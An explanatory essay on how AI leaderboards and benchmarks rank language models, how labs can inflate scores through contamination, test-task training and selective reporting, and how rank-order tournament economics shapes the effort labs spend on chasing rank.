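# Rank competition among AI labs and the incentive to game benchmarks

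## How AI leaderboards work and how a score can rise without a better model

AI labs, the companies and research groups that train AI models, publicly compare their models, usually on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public list that ranks models by benchmark score or by users' votes. Labs quote these results when they release a model. In its launch post for *GPT-6 Astra*, one of the strongest current systems, OpenAI reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.

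Benchmarks have influenced the direction of AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts that in 1987 the AI methods of the day did no better than plain statistics on the US defence research agency's first speech-transcription benchmark, and that this result helped dry up interest and funding. In 2012 a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and set off the deep-learning boom.

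Researchers have had a scientific reason to care about rank, apart from marketing. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues for reading the order of the models and ignoring their scores. A model's accuracy on one set of images does not carry over to another set, but the ranking of models largely does. Researchers built a dataset of noisy web images that resembled ImageNet in little except size, trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and got the same ranking as on ImageNet.

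### Fixed tests and votes

The older kind of leaderboard uses fixed tests. MMLU, for years the best-known test of language models (the text-predicting systems behind chatbots), has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. GSM8K has multi-step school mathematics problems. A model's score is the percentage it gets right, and the leaderboard ranks models by score. Leaderboards that combine many tests are less stable. Hardt writes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that adding weak models to such a leaderboard can change the order at the top.

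The other kind has no answer key. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names, and later votes do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its main text board. The site runs separate boards for images, search, web development and other uses. In June it launched one for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. That board draws on users' behaviour, such as retries and signs of disapproval, and not only on preference votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

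Simply counting wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets a single number, its Bradley-Terry score or rating, and the fit looks for the set of ratings under which the recorded votes are most likely. If model A has rating a and model B has rating b, the chance that a voter prefers A is

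P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

The 400 comes from chess. Arpad Elo, who devised the chess ratings, chose the scale so that a 200-point lead means roughly a 75% chance of winning, according to the University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024). Arena adds 1,000 to every rating to make the numbers look like chess ratings, but adding 5,000 instead would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between two ratings. An Arena rating is therefore meaningful only relative to other models' ratings, whereas a score of 90% on MMLU means something even if no other model takes the test.

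On the November 22 leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, and the model in tenth place had 1,501. Ignoring ties, that 26-point difference means that voters who saw answers from both would prefer the top model about 54% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−26/400)) ≈ 0.537). The 7-point difference between first and second place corresponds to about 51%.

Differences that small are hard to tell from noise, the part of a score that comes from chance. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena led by researchers at the competing lab Cohere, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 points and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance could explain the gap. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena by the Chinese news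 site IT之家, treats gaps within the margin of error as ties. In the week to November 22, the board still numbered places seven to ten separately, although seventh and tenth were only 2 points apart.

The order also depends on the ranking method. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* reports that four ranking systems could produce different results from the same votes. Bradley-Terry did well only when all models had been compared a similar number of times; otherwise a new model could look stronger than it was. LMArena described a reweighting step for models with fewer votes, and in May 2026 Arena began to correct for voters' tendency to favour the answer on the left in one type of comparison.

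### What changed with language models

ImageNet and other benchmarks of its time supplied both a training set and a test set. Everyone trained on the same data, so a higher score mostly reflected a better method. Researchers could still tune their systems to the test through repeated attempts, but the rankings held up fairly well. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) points out that most language-model benchmarks supply only the test. The lab chooses the training data, usually starting with a large part of the public internet. An outsider looking at the score doesn't know how much practice material for the test the model was trained on, or whether it was trained on the test itself.

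Hardt compares AI models to students taking an exam, which may rank a weaker student who crammed above a stronger one who did not. Benchmarks seem to misrank models in this way often. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that benchmarks of similar skills rank the same models in contradictory orders, and they attribute the conflict to unequal preparation.

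### Raising the score without raising the ability

The crudest way to raise a score is to train on the test items. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, whether somebody put them there or a web crawler collected them. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. The rule that test data should never be in the training set is old and undisputed, but following it takes some work. A word-for-word search misses paraphrased questions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcut-taking by AI agents, notes that test content can also enter through other datasets derived from the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from twelve groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and overlap in meaning.

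A held-out test keeps its questions hidden from developers until their models have been scored, so developers cannot train the models on those questions. It does much less to stop a lab from preparing a model for the type of question on the test, because the lab can do that without seeing the questions.

Training on the test task means training on material that resembles a benchmark's tasks and format without containing the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt coined the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Their examples include labs that mix question-and-answer templates into the early training data, and labs that try several mixtures of training data and keep the one that does best on the benchmarks. The second method is subtler because it doesn't require anyone to write practice questions.

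Training models on questions similar to a benchmark's can have a large effect on their scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors compared 56 models with public weights, some trained before November 2023 and some after. For the same amount of computing power, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. When the team gave every model the same additional training on similar questions, the older models caught up, and no significant gap remained. Memorised test items are a poor explanation for the newer models' lead, because on two other benchmarks they had an advantage only after the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of the effect's size today, but they show that preparation can account for most of several years' apparent progress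 on a famous test.

Training on the test task usually breaks no rule. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say it "is not a malpractice", and Chen and colleagues add that benchmark rules often do not exclude it and that outsiders can hardly detect it. Labs also know how to do it. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising scores is expensive, but that the steps are much clearer than those for building a meaningful benchmark for the best current models.

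In best-of-N selection, a lab tests N versions of a model and publishes only the one that scores highest. This needs no extra training. If the versions differ, part of the gain may be real, since one of them may be better. The rest is luck, because each measured score is the version's true level plus noise, and the highest score is more likely than the others to include a lucky draw. Even if all N versions are equally good, the expected value of the highest score is above that of any single score, as long as there is some noise and N is at least 2. Cohere's twin models are an example with N = 2. A lab that published only the higher-scoring copy would show 1,069 for a model whose two results average about 1,060.

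Arena lets labs test several versions of a model privately before release. After Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, LMArena promised in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* to state explicitly that every lab may do this. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes that statement. The lab gets the results in private and may withdraw a version. If it then releases a model it tested this way, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. The fresh votes should remove any gain from luck, but not the gain from picking the version that Arena's voters like best, which may not be the best version for other uses. The policy forbids a lab from getting a score for an early version and then releasing a different model. If that happens, Arena takes the entry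 down until it can evaluate the model again.

A lab can raise its score without changing the model by using favourable settings or reporting results selectively. Many models can spend more or less computation on an answer, and Arena lists Claude Opus 5 twice, at "high" and at "max" effort. A lab may also choose the standing instructions that its model receives on Arena. On fixed tests, the number of solved examples shown before each question is also a setting. The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face, used the same number for every model, with five examples on MMLU and 25 on ARC, a set of school-level questions. In a launch post, the lab itself can choose the settings, which tests to show and which rivals to include, and it breaks no rule unless it misstates what it did.

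### Gaming and cheating

Benchmark gaming is any action that raises a model's score or rank more than it raises the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The term covers cheating, but also lawful and even well-meant conduct. Suppose a team adds a hundred thousand school mathematics problems to its training data because users keep asking for help with homework. If the model gets better at mathematics but its GSM8K score rises by more than that improvement, the excess is gaming, even though the team meant no harm and users benefit. An engineer whose web crawl picks up test questions unnoticed has also gamed the test.

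Cheating is a narrower category that means knowingly breaking a stated rule, or misdescribing what one tested and how. It includes deliberate training on test items, but not training on the test task where the rules leave that open, best-of-N selection under Arena's policy, or an openly stated choice of settings. The wider definition is harder to apply because it compares the score with an ability that nobody observes directly. For example, people can disagree about whether skill at multiple-choice questions is part of what MMLU should measure or a distortion of it. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors concede that what one developer sees as an unfair advantage, another may see as a feature, and the makers of many benchmarks never settled the question.

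All of this could happen without competition for rank. A lab with no rivals might inflate a score to impress a customer who wants to see 90%, and a crawler collects test questions whether or not labs are competing. Competition for rank adds a reward for placing above others. A two-point difference on Arena changes the expected win rate by only about 0.3 percentage points, but in November two points separated tenth place from seventh. As Chen and colleagues stress, one model can move up only if another moves down. Economists call this kind of contest a rank-order tournament. If competition for rank pushes labs to game benchmarks, gaming should be heaviest where one place brings a much larger reward than the next. If scores alone are enough, labs should game about as much on tests that nobody turns into a ranking.

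## What a high rank is worth to a lab

A high rank benefits a lab only by influencing the people who see it. Customers may choose the model, investors may value the company more highly, journalists may write about it, and engineers may want to work there. A lab can also pay its own staff a bonus for reaching first place, which would give them a reason to care about rank even if no customer did.

How these rewards are divided among the places matters at least as much as their total. In tournament models, contestants' effort depends on the prize gap, the difference in reward between one place and the next. Suppose a leaderboard brings the labs on it a total of 100 units of reward. If the winner takes all, first place is worth 100. If buyers shortlist the top five and then choose on other grounds, each of those places is worth 20. The reward may also decline smoothly, say by the same amount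 at each of ten places.

| Prize shape | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 6th | Prize gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 between 1st and 2nd |
| Equal prizes for the top five | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 between 5th and 6th |
| Smooth decline over ten places | 18.2 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 1.8 at every step |

A lab that gamed a benchmark to move from second place to first would gain 100 units if the winner takes all, nothing if the top five share equally, and about 2 if the reward declines smoothly with rank. A lab that moved from sixth to fifth would gain nothing if the winner takes all, 20 units if the top five share equally, and about 2 under the smooth decline.

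### Attention

Press attention is the benefit of a high rank that people assert most often and measure least. Singh and colleagues write that Arena holds "enormous sway over media", and cite articles in the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. The Bloomberg headline, from February 2025, was about how Arena had announced the Chinese lab DeepSeek before it became famous. Little-known labs probably have the most to gain from such coverage. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that consumers, investors and technology companies treat such rankings as a credible and economically relevant signal. Neither paper estimates the monetary value of these effects.

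People bet money on which lab will rank first, although the winnings go to bettors and not to labs. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January?* lists bets on which company would own the highest-scoring model on Arena's text leaderboard at noon Eastern time on January 31, 2026. Google won. Only bets on the first-place company paid out, and in a tie the company whose name came first in the alphabet would have won outright. Trading came to $29.0 million, but about half of that was on Meituan and Mistral, which had almost no chance, so the total overstates how much was at stake.

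Trading on whether OpenAI would come first totaled $1.6 million. For the same date and scoring, Struct's *Will OpenAI have the third best AI model* shows $129,000 on whether it would come third, about a twelfth as much. Another pair of bets used Arena's default scores, which adjust for answer length and formatting. Struct's *Will xAI have the top AI model at the end of January* shows $109,000 on whether xAI would come first, and Struct's *Will OpenAI have the 2 AI model at the end of January* shows $13,000 on whether OpenAI would come second. This second comparison is looser because the two bets are on different companies.

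Bettors, at least, care far more about first place than about second or third. This is weak evidence of what labs earn from a high rank, because bettors may just prefer the simpler question and the same dollar can change hands many times. The sums they bet are also small for public prediction markets, which trade billions of dollars a month according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026).

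### Usage

Customers' choices are easier to measure, mostly because OpenRouter, a service through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models, publishes how many tokens each model handles. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write, and labs charge by the token.) Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) matched these figures to Arena ratings in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*. Models within 150 points of Arena's leader handled 70% of the observed tokens. The researchers could match only 71.3% of tokens to a rated model and counted the rest as outside the 150 points, so the share among matched tokens must have been above 90%.

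The 70% figure shows that developers mostly avoid models that are far behind, but 150 points is too wide a band to show whether first place is worth more than tenth. Under Arena's formula, the leader would still lose about three votes in ten to a model 150 points behind, and on November 22 the model in tenth place was only 26 points behind. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, covers 53 heavily used models. Their median rating was 75 points below the highest, so more than half of them would fall within 150 points of the top regardless of how usage was divided among them.

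Raman and colleagues also report how concentrated usage is, as an effective number of models. This is the number of equally used models that would give the same concentration as the real, unequal shares:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ is the first model's share of tokens, s₂ the second's, and so on. Four models with a quarter each give 1/(4 × 0.0625) = 4. If one model has 70% and three have 10% each, the result is 1/0.52, about 1.9. Between January 2025 and August 2026 the effective number rose 2.4-fold for models and 2.7-fold for developers. It is never below 1, so by the end it was at least 2.4 for models and 2.7 for developers. If one model had taken nearly all the tokens, both numbers would have been close to 1.

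Some of the rise may come from users having more models to choose from. OpenRouter's catalogue grew from 253 models to 651 during 2025, according to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Their data also show that the most used model typically kept its lead for only a few months. The ten most used models in December 2025 had about 60% of usage that month, about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had been released.

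The top model scored above 0.7 on an index of eight benchmarks from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but about 90% of usage, measured in tokens, went to models scoring 0.6 or less. Token counts don't measure revenue, though, because prices vary. In the simplest of the study's price comparisons, each extra 0.01 on the index went with a 3.9% higher price, so a model at 0.7 would cost nearly 50% more per token than one at 0.6. The index alone explained only about a tenth of the variation in prices.

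Usage also differs from rank in that one lab can gain it without another losing it. When the market is growing, a lab can fall two places and still have more customers than before. Weekly tokens in Lisk's data rose from 3.2 trillion to 9.9 trillion in six months. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet series mainly took usage from older Sonnets, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 became popular without immediately reducing the usage of other models.

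OpenRouter is only one of the ways people use language models, as Lisk points out. Its data exclude people who chat in a lab's own app and companies that buy directly from a lab. Its customers lean towards start-ups and app developers, and close to half of recent usage in Demirer and colleagues' data was for programming. For some requests, software picks the model. Switching models is also unusually easy on OpenRouter, so usage probably spreads and turns over faster than it would among large companies with contracts.

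Demirer and colleagues partly make up for this with records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers probably include more established firms. In any given month up to mid-2025, at least half of the firms used a single model, and most of those that used several gave over 90% of their usage to one. Each firm's choice is therefore close to winner-takes-all, although the firms don't all choose the same model.

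### Which shape fits

Usage fits a winner-takes-all pattern badly. It is harder to tell whether a leading group gets equal rewards or rewards decline smoothly with rank. There is a good statistical case for treating the leaders as tied. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) sorted models on 14 benchmarks into tiers that allow for sampling noise, and the top tier held more than one model on 12 of them. A buyer who knew this would have little reason to pay extra for the top-ranked model.

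Some readers do seem to use leaderboards to make a shortlist. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, who all distrusted the rankings but used them anyway to narrow the search. What their colleagues used mattered more for the final choice. Eight academics are a small sample and not typical customers, but if buyers do work this way, each buyer gives every model on their shortlist the same benefit from its rank. Because shortlists differ in length, the total benefit across buyers would decline smoothly with rank. That seems the best guess for usage as a whole, with extra attention for whoever is first.

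### Many first places

Total usage may be the wrong measure, because labs compete on many leaderboards at once. In August 2025 OpenAI released several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and later submitted them to Arena. These models were clearly weaker than OpenAI's best closed models and had no chance of ranking first overall. Hays and colleagues argue that a lab that cared only about overall first place would not do this.

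In their model, a lab gives a weight to each leaderboard it cares about, such as those for all models, open-weight models, or models below a certain price or response time. The weights add up to 1, and the lab's payoff is the total weight of the leaderboards on which it has the top model. Suppose a lab puts 0.5 on the overall leaderboard, 0.3 on open-weight models and 0.2 on cheap ones. If it leads the open-weight and cheap leaderboards, its payoff is 0.5, even if it ranks far down the overall leaderboard.

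There is decent evidence that these smaller contests correspond to separate groups of customers. Lisk estimated how OpenRouter's users respond to prices. When one product's price rises by 1%, usage of another product in the same group, open or closed, rises by about 0.126% on average, compared with only about 0.008% for a product in the other group. The ratio is about 15, with a 95% range from 10 to 49. Lisk chose the two groups in advance, so the estimate doesn't show that open versus closed is the most important division.

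Buyers also differ in what they will pay and what they use models for. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes companies that pay high prices for critical tasks, and hobbyists and automated pipelines that use cheap models. The OECD uses the term "AI Economic Frontier" for the best performance available at each price, so in effect there is a first place at every price. In the data of Demirer and colleagues, no model led in every use. The models used for programming averaged 0.51 on the benchmark index, compared with 0.32 for translation. Raman and colleagues count 28 categories in which Arena publishes ratings.

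This makes the usage figures harder to interpret. A lab that is eighth overall may be first among open models and have a strong reason to defend that place. If each small market rewarded its winner far more than the runners-up, usage across all of them would still look widely spread. The OpenRouter totals are therefore evidence against a single winner-takes-all contest, but not against many small ones. Hays and colleagues' model uses a winner-takes-all payoff on each leaderboard, but they assumed this because it explains what labs submit, and did not estimate it from sales.

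### Whether rank brings customers

None of the usage evidence shows that a high rank itself increases use, because better models tend to rank higher and developers would use them more even if nobody published a ranking. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, state, citing a 2024 paper, that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, but one would expect that correlation even if customers never looked at leaderboards. Raman and colleagues make no causal claim for their own figures.

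*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) shows what a market with no prize for rank might look like. Each buyer will consider any model that meets their minimum quality. The price a lab can charge depends on how many buyers its model satisfies, not on its rank among rivals. If buyers' minimums were high, usage in such a market would also cluster near the top of Arena. A lab might still game a benchmark if buyers judged quality by the score, but it would be trying to meet their minimums and would not care whether it came first or fourth.

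Ordinary demand estimates cannot distinguish between these accounts. Lisk, for example, uses one Arena rating per model, collected at the end of the period, as a proxy for quality. If a high rating itself attracts customers, the estimate combines that effect with the effect of quality.

No published study seems to have separated the effect of a model's rank from the effect of its quality. *The Trust Paradox* leaves to future work whether seeing a leaderboard changes which model people choose. Researchers could start with near-ties. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing two votes out of tens of thousands changed which model was first on Chatbot Arena. Voters rated the two models practically equal, so if the one on top then gained users at the other's expense, rank would be a likely cause. Researchers could also study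 cases where a change in Arena's method reorders models overnight. The models compared would have to be already on sale at similar prices, because a new leader is often also a new release and gets launch publicity.

Such a study would settle how much a high rank adds to sales, but labs have to act on what they believe it adds. A lab that thinks first place increases sales has a reason to pursue it even if customers ignore rankings.

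## How a prize for rank sets effort: the Lazear and Rosen model

Once a lab has estimated what a higher rank is worth, it has to decide how much to spend on reaching it. The standard economic account of that choice began with executive pay. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, asked why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, although the person's skills do not. They answered that the president's salary is a prize that gets people to work harder in the years before the winner is known. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the same model to two AI labs competing on one benchmark.

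### Two labs and one prize gap

Suppose two identical labs, A and B, each train a model for the same benchmark. Each lab's score is

score = μ + ε

Here μ is the lab's effort, measured in the points it adds to the score on average, and ε is noise that averages zero. Neither lab controls its noise, and the two labs' noise terms are independent. Effort costs C(μ), and each extra point costs more than the one before. The lab with the higher score gets W₁ and the other gets W₂, whatever the margin.

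If A wins with probability P, its expected payoff is

P·W₁ + (1 − P)·W₂ − C(μ_A)

A wins when its lead in effort, μ_A − μ_B, is larger than ε_B − ε_A, the amount by which B was luckier. Let g be the probability density of that difference in luck. If A adds one more point of effort, its chance of winning rises by about g(μ_A − μ_B), which is roughly the chance that it would otherwise have lost by less than a point. The extra point is therefore worth (W₁ − W₂)·g(μ_A − μ_B), and A should keep adding effort until the next point costs that much:

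C′(μ_A) = (W₁ − W₂)·g(μ_A − μ_B)

C′ is the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more point. B faces the same condition with the labels swapped. Because the labs are identical they choose the same effort, so the difference in effort is zero and the condition becomes

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂)·g(0)

If the noise in each score is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the difference between two scores has standard deviation σ√2, and g(0) = 1/(2σ√π).

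Suppose first place is worth $100 million more than second, σ is 10 points, and the marginal cost is $0.2 million times μ, so that the tenth point costs about $2 million. A σ of 10 is plausible for a new model on Arena, because Cohere's twin models had margins of error of about 20 points either way, and such margins usually span about two standard deviations. Then g(0) is about 0.028, so one more point of effort raises a lab's chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points, which is worth $2.8 million. Each lab stops when the next point would cost more than that, at 2.82/0.2, or about 14 points, having spent about $20 million.

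Each lab still wins only half the time, as it would if neither had made any effort, but the effort may have produced better AI models. In Lazear and Rosen's 1981 model, effort always raises real output, and a contestant has no way to raise only the measured score.

Haupt and colleagues get the same expression with σ set to 1. In their version, effort covers several activities, such as early training on large amounts of text and later fine-tuning on worked examples. The prize gap scales all of these together, while the benchmark's question weights determine the mix. A bigger prize for first place would make labs work harder on what the benchmark already rewards.

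### What raises and lowers effort

In the example, doubling the prize gap to $200 million doubles effort to about 28 points and quadruples each lab's spending to about $80 million. If the gap stays at $100 million, doubling σ to 20 points halves effort to about 7 points, because an extra point of effort is less likely to decide the result.

Adding the same amount to both prizes does not change effort. Lazear and Rosen point out that the level of the prizes affects only the decision to enter. If the market for AI grows and every lab gains equally, more labs may find the contest worth joining, but those already in it have no more reason than before to compete for rank.

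Effort also depends on how close the contestants are. Suppose A starts 20 points ahead because it has more computing power. The bell curve is lower at 20 than at zero, so an extra point is worth only about $1 million to either lab, and both cut their effort to about 5 points. With a 40-point head start, an extra point is worth roughly $50,000. The leader cuts its effort as much as the chaser does, because neither expects a little more work to change the order. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) attributes marginal incentives to near ties for the same reason. The pressure to gain points should be greatest where many models have similar scores, as at the top of Arena's text board.

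"More noise" needs a careful definition, because a higher variance does not always mean less effort. In *How noise affects effort in tournaments*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) compare two distributions of luck between −1 and 1: a triangle with its peak at zero, where most contestants have middling luck, and a V shape, where most are either very lucky or very unlucky. Contests of two or three players produce the same effort under both. With four or more players, the V-shaped distribution produces more effort, even though its variance is three times as high.

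Drugov and Ryvkin show that if the distance between any two percentiles of luck is at least as large in one contest as in another, and sometimes larger, the first contest produces less effort for any number of players and any set of prizes. Collecting more votes or adding similar questions to a test shrinks all these distances, so the simple rule that less noise means more effort holds for the most common way of making a leaderboard more precise. Doubling the number of questions divides the sampling noise by √2. If all the noise came from sampling, that would raise effort in the two-lab example from 14 points to about 20.

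### More labs and more prizes

With more than two labs, each lab has to beat its luckiest rival to win. The table extends the example to several equal labs, with $100 million for first place and nothing for the rest.

| Number of labs | Effort of each lab (points) | Total effort (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 14.1 | 42.3 |
| 5 | 11.6 | 58.1 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 76.9 |

Adding a third lab leaves each lab's effort unchanged, and each lab added after that lowers it. Ryvkin and Drugov prove in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments* (2020) that this pattern holds for any symmetric distribution of noise with a single peak. With more rivals, the best of them is likely to have had exceptional luck. Few labs have luck that good, so near ties for first place become rarer and extra effort is less likely to decide who wins.

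The effect of adding rivals is different for other kinds of noise. If every amount of luck within a range is equally likely, the number of rivals doesn't affect individual effort. If good luck is more common than bad, adding rivals raises individual effort. If the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous strokes of luck are rare but not negligible, even total effort can fall as labs join. In one of Ryvkin and Drugov's examples, going from two contestants to three cuts total effort by a quarter.

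Ryvkin and Drugov know of only one experiment, by List and co-authors, that varied the shape of the noise. Individual effort rose or fell with the number of players much as the theory predicts, and total effort rose in all three versions. None of the versions used heavy-tailed noise, so the prediction that more rivals can reduce total effort remains untested.

Which case fits AI depends on where the luck comes from. Sampling error on a test with thousands of questions is close to normal, so on a crowded benchmark, adding labs should reduce each lab's effort but raise the total. Luck in research may instead have heavy tails, as Ryvkin and Drugov argue it does in innovation, because many attempts fail and a few produce breakthroughs. If first place usually goes to a lab that makes a breakthrough, extra rivals may discourage every lab.

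*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a different model and reaches the opposite conclusion, that each lab races harder when there are more labs. In this model, faster development raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hit every lab, but each lab counts only its own share of the harm, and that share shrinks as more labs join. The result assumes that the industry's total risk at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own risk, labs may slow down instead. The nearest equivalent on a leaderboard would be a shared loss of trust in the scores, which the 1981 model doesn't include.

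Most leaderboards reward more than one place. Effort then depends on every prize gap, each weighted by how likely a near tie is at that place:

C′(μ) = B₁(W₁ − W₂) + B₂(W₂ − W₃) + …

B₁ is the weight for the step between first and second, and so on. With ten equal labs, the same costs and noise as before, and $100 million divided in the three ways described earlier, each lab puts in 7.7 points of effort if the winner takes all, 3.7 if the top five get equal prizes, and 2.3 if prizes decline smoothly over ten places. Near ties are more common in the middle of the field, so a dollar of prize gap between fifth and sixth place has about 2.4 times the effect of a dollar between first and second. But the gap after fifth place is only $20 million with equal prizes, while the gap after first is $100 million when the winner takes all, so the winner-takes-all contest produces more effort. If the rewards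 from usage do decline smoothly, as the evidence on customers suggests, they give labs a fairly weak reason to chase rank, and the extra attention for first place may matter more than its size suggests.

With three equal labs and symmetric noise, the second prize has no effect on effort. In the working-paper version of their article, Lazear and Rosen (1979) show that a little more effort raises the chance of coming first and lowers the chance of coming last by the same amount, so the chance of coming second does not change.

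### A rival or a fixed standard

A company could also skip the contest and pay a bonus to anyone whose output passes a set level. Lazear and Rosen observe that this can create the same incentive as competition against another worker. If the standard is s, a lab passes when μ + ε is above s, and its best effort satisfies

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂)·f(s − μ)

where f is the density of the noise in one lab's score. The condition has the same form as before, with the standard in place of the rival. If the standard equals the score the lab expects to get, normal noise with σ = 10 gives f(0) ≈ 0.040. That is higher than the 0.028 for two labs because only one score is noisy. A prize gap of about $71 million for reaching the standard therefore produces the same 14 points of effort as $100 million for beating a rival.

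Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024), in *Tournaments with a Standard*, find that a standard raises effort most when it is set at an especially common level of performance, which for a bell curve is the expected score. A standard far above or below that level does little, because a small improvement rarely changes whether someone meets it. Many contests combine a standard with a ranking. For example, the Netflix Prize, for the best algorithm for predicting film ratings, required an improvement of at least 10% on Netflix's own system.

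For AI labs, this means that hard work on a benchmark is poor evidence of competition for rank, since a lab that only wants to reach the 90% score a customer requires could work just as hard. The two kinds of lab should differ in how they react to other labs. When a rival releases a much stronger model, the value of an extra point changes for a lab that wants to come first, but not for one that wants 90%.

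A prize for rank and a prize for reaching a set score also differ when a surprise affects every contestant. If a test turns out harder than expected and every lab loses 10 points, the order doesn't change, but fewer labs reach 90%. In *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, Green and Stokey (1983) describe a tournament as measuring each contestant against a random standard, the other contestants' output. They find that when such common shocks are large enough, an employer with risk-averse workers does better with a tournament than with separate contracts. Without common shocks, separate contracts are better, because ranking workers only adds other people's luck to their pay. Hardt's argument for reading ranks and ignoring scores relies on a similar common shock, a change of dataset.

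### Why a stable outcome needs noise

The derivation assumed that neither lab would rather do something completely different, such as give up. In a footnote, Lazear and Rosen warn that this assumption can fail: "Contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor."

In the example, quadrupling the number of questions would cut σ from 10 points to 5 if all the noise came from sampling. The formula would then give 28 points of effort, at a cost of about $80 million per lab. But each lab has only an even chance at a $100 million prize, so it would expect to lose about $30 million and would do better to spend nothing and take second place. If one lab does that, its rival needs only about 10 points of effort to be fairly safe. The first lab's best reply to 10 is then 17, the rival's best reply to 17 is 22, and the first lab's best reply to 22 is 25. The best reply to 25 is to spend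 nothing, and the cycle restarts.

No pair of fixed effort levels is stable in this case. An equilibrium would require the labs to randomise, so that neither could predict the other's effort. With the costs in the example, the stable outcome disappears when σ falls below about 6.4 points. Haupt and colleagues attach the same condition to their model of labs. Drugov and Ryvkin, citing Morgan, Tumlinson and Vardy, write that when noise is too low, some players drop out and effort falls.

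When a narrow win earns a large prize, a more precise leaderboard thus strengthens the incentive only up to a point. Beyond that point, labs would likely spend erratically and sit out some contests. If rewards decline smoothly across places, a lab loses less by coming second and has less reason to give up.

### Where AI labs depart from the model

In the 1981 model, employers choose the prizes and compete for workers. That competition pushes the prize gap to the level where the cost of one more unit of effort equals the value it produces. In the two-lab example, a gap of $100 million would be right if each point were worth $2.8 million to users. The rewards for leaderboard rank come from customers, investors and the press, and nobody adjusts them in this way, so the effort they produce may be too high or too low.

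The maker of a benchmark can still choose the questions and their weights. Haupt and colleagues work out the best weights when the prize gap is fixed and only the winner's model is used, although both labs spend effort. If the gap is too large relative to the social value of the improvements, the best benchmark gives extra weight to noisy questions, because noise weakens an incentive that is too strong.

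Labs also differ in strength. Lazear and Rosen show that when everyone knows which contestant is weaker, a head start for that contestant can restore the right effort on both sides. In the competitive market they model, the head start is about half the difference between the two, so the stronger contestant keeps an edge. Leaderboards have no head starts, but separate rankings for open or cheap models partly serve the same purpose by grouping similar models together.

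Raman and colleagues build these differences into a contest over several skills. In one of their examples, each of two labs gets four times as much from work on one skill as its rival does, and each puts all its effort into its own speciality. They assume that a lab cares about its average win rate against the others, which rises gradually, so reaching first place brings no jump in reward. Their model has a stable outcome in which no lab randomizes its effort if returns to effort diminish fast enough compared with the curvature of the win-rate formula. On Arena, they find that labs improve most in the categories where they lag, and that the top has become more crowded. If the prizes stayed the same, the Lazear and Rosen model would predict a stronger incentive to chase rank as the gaps between labs narrowed.

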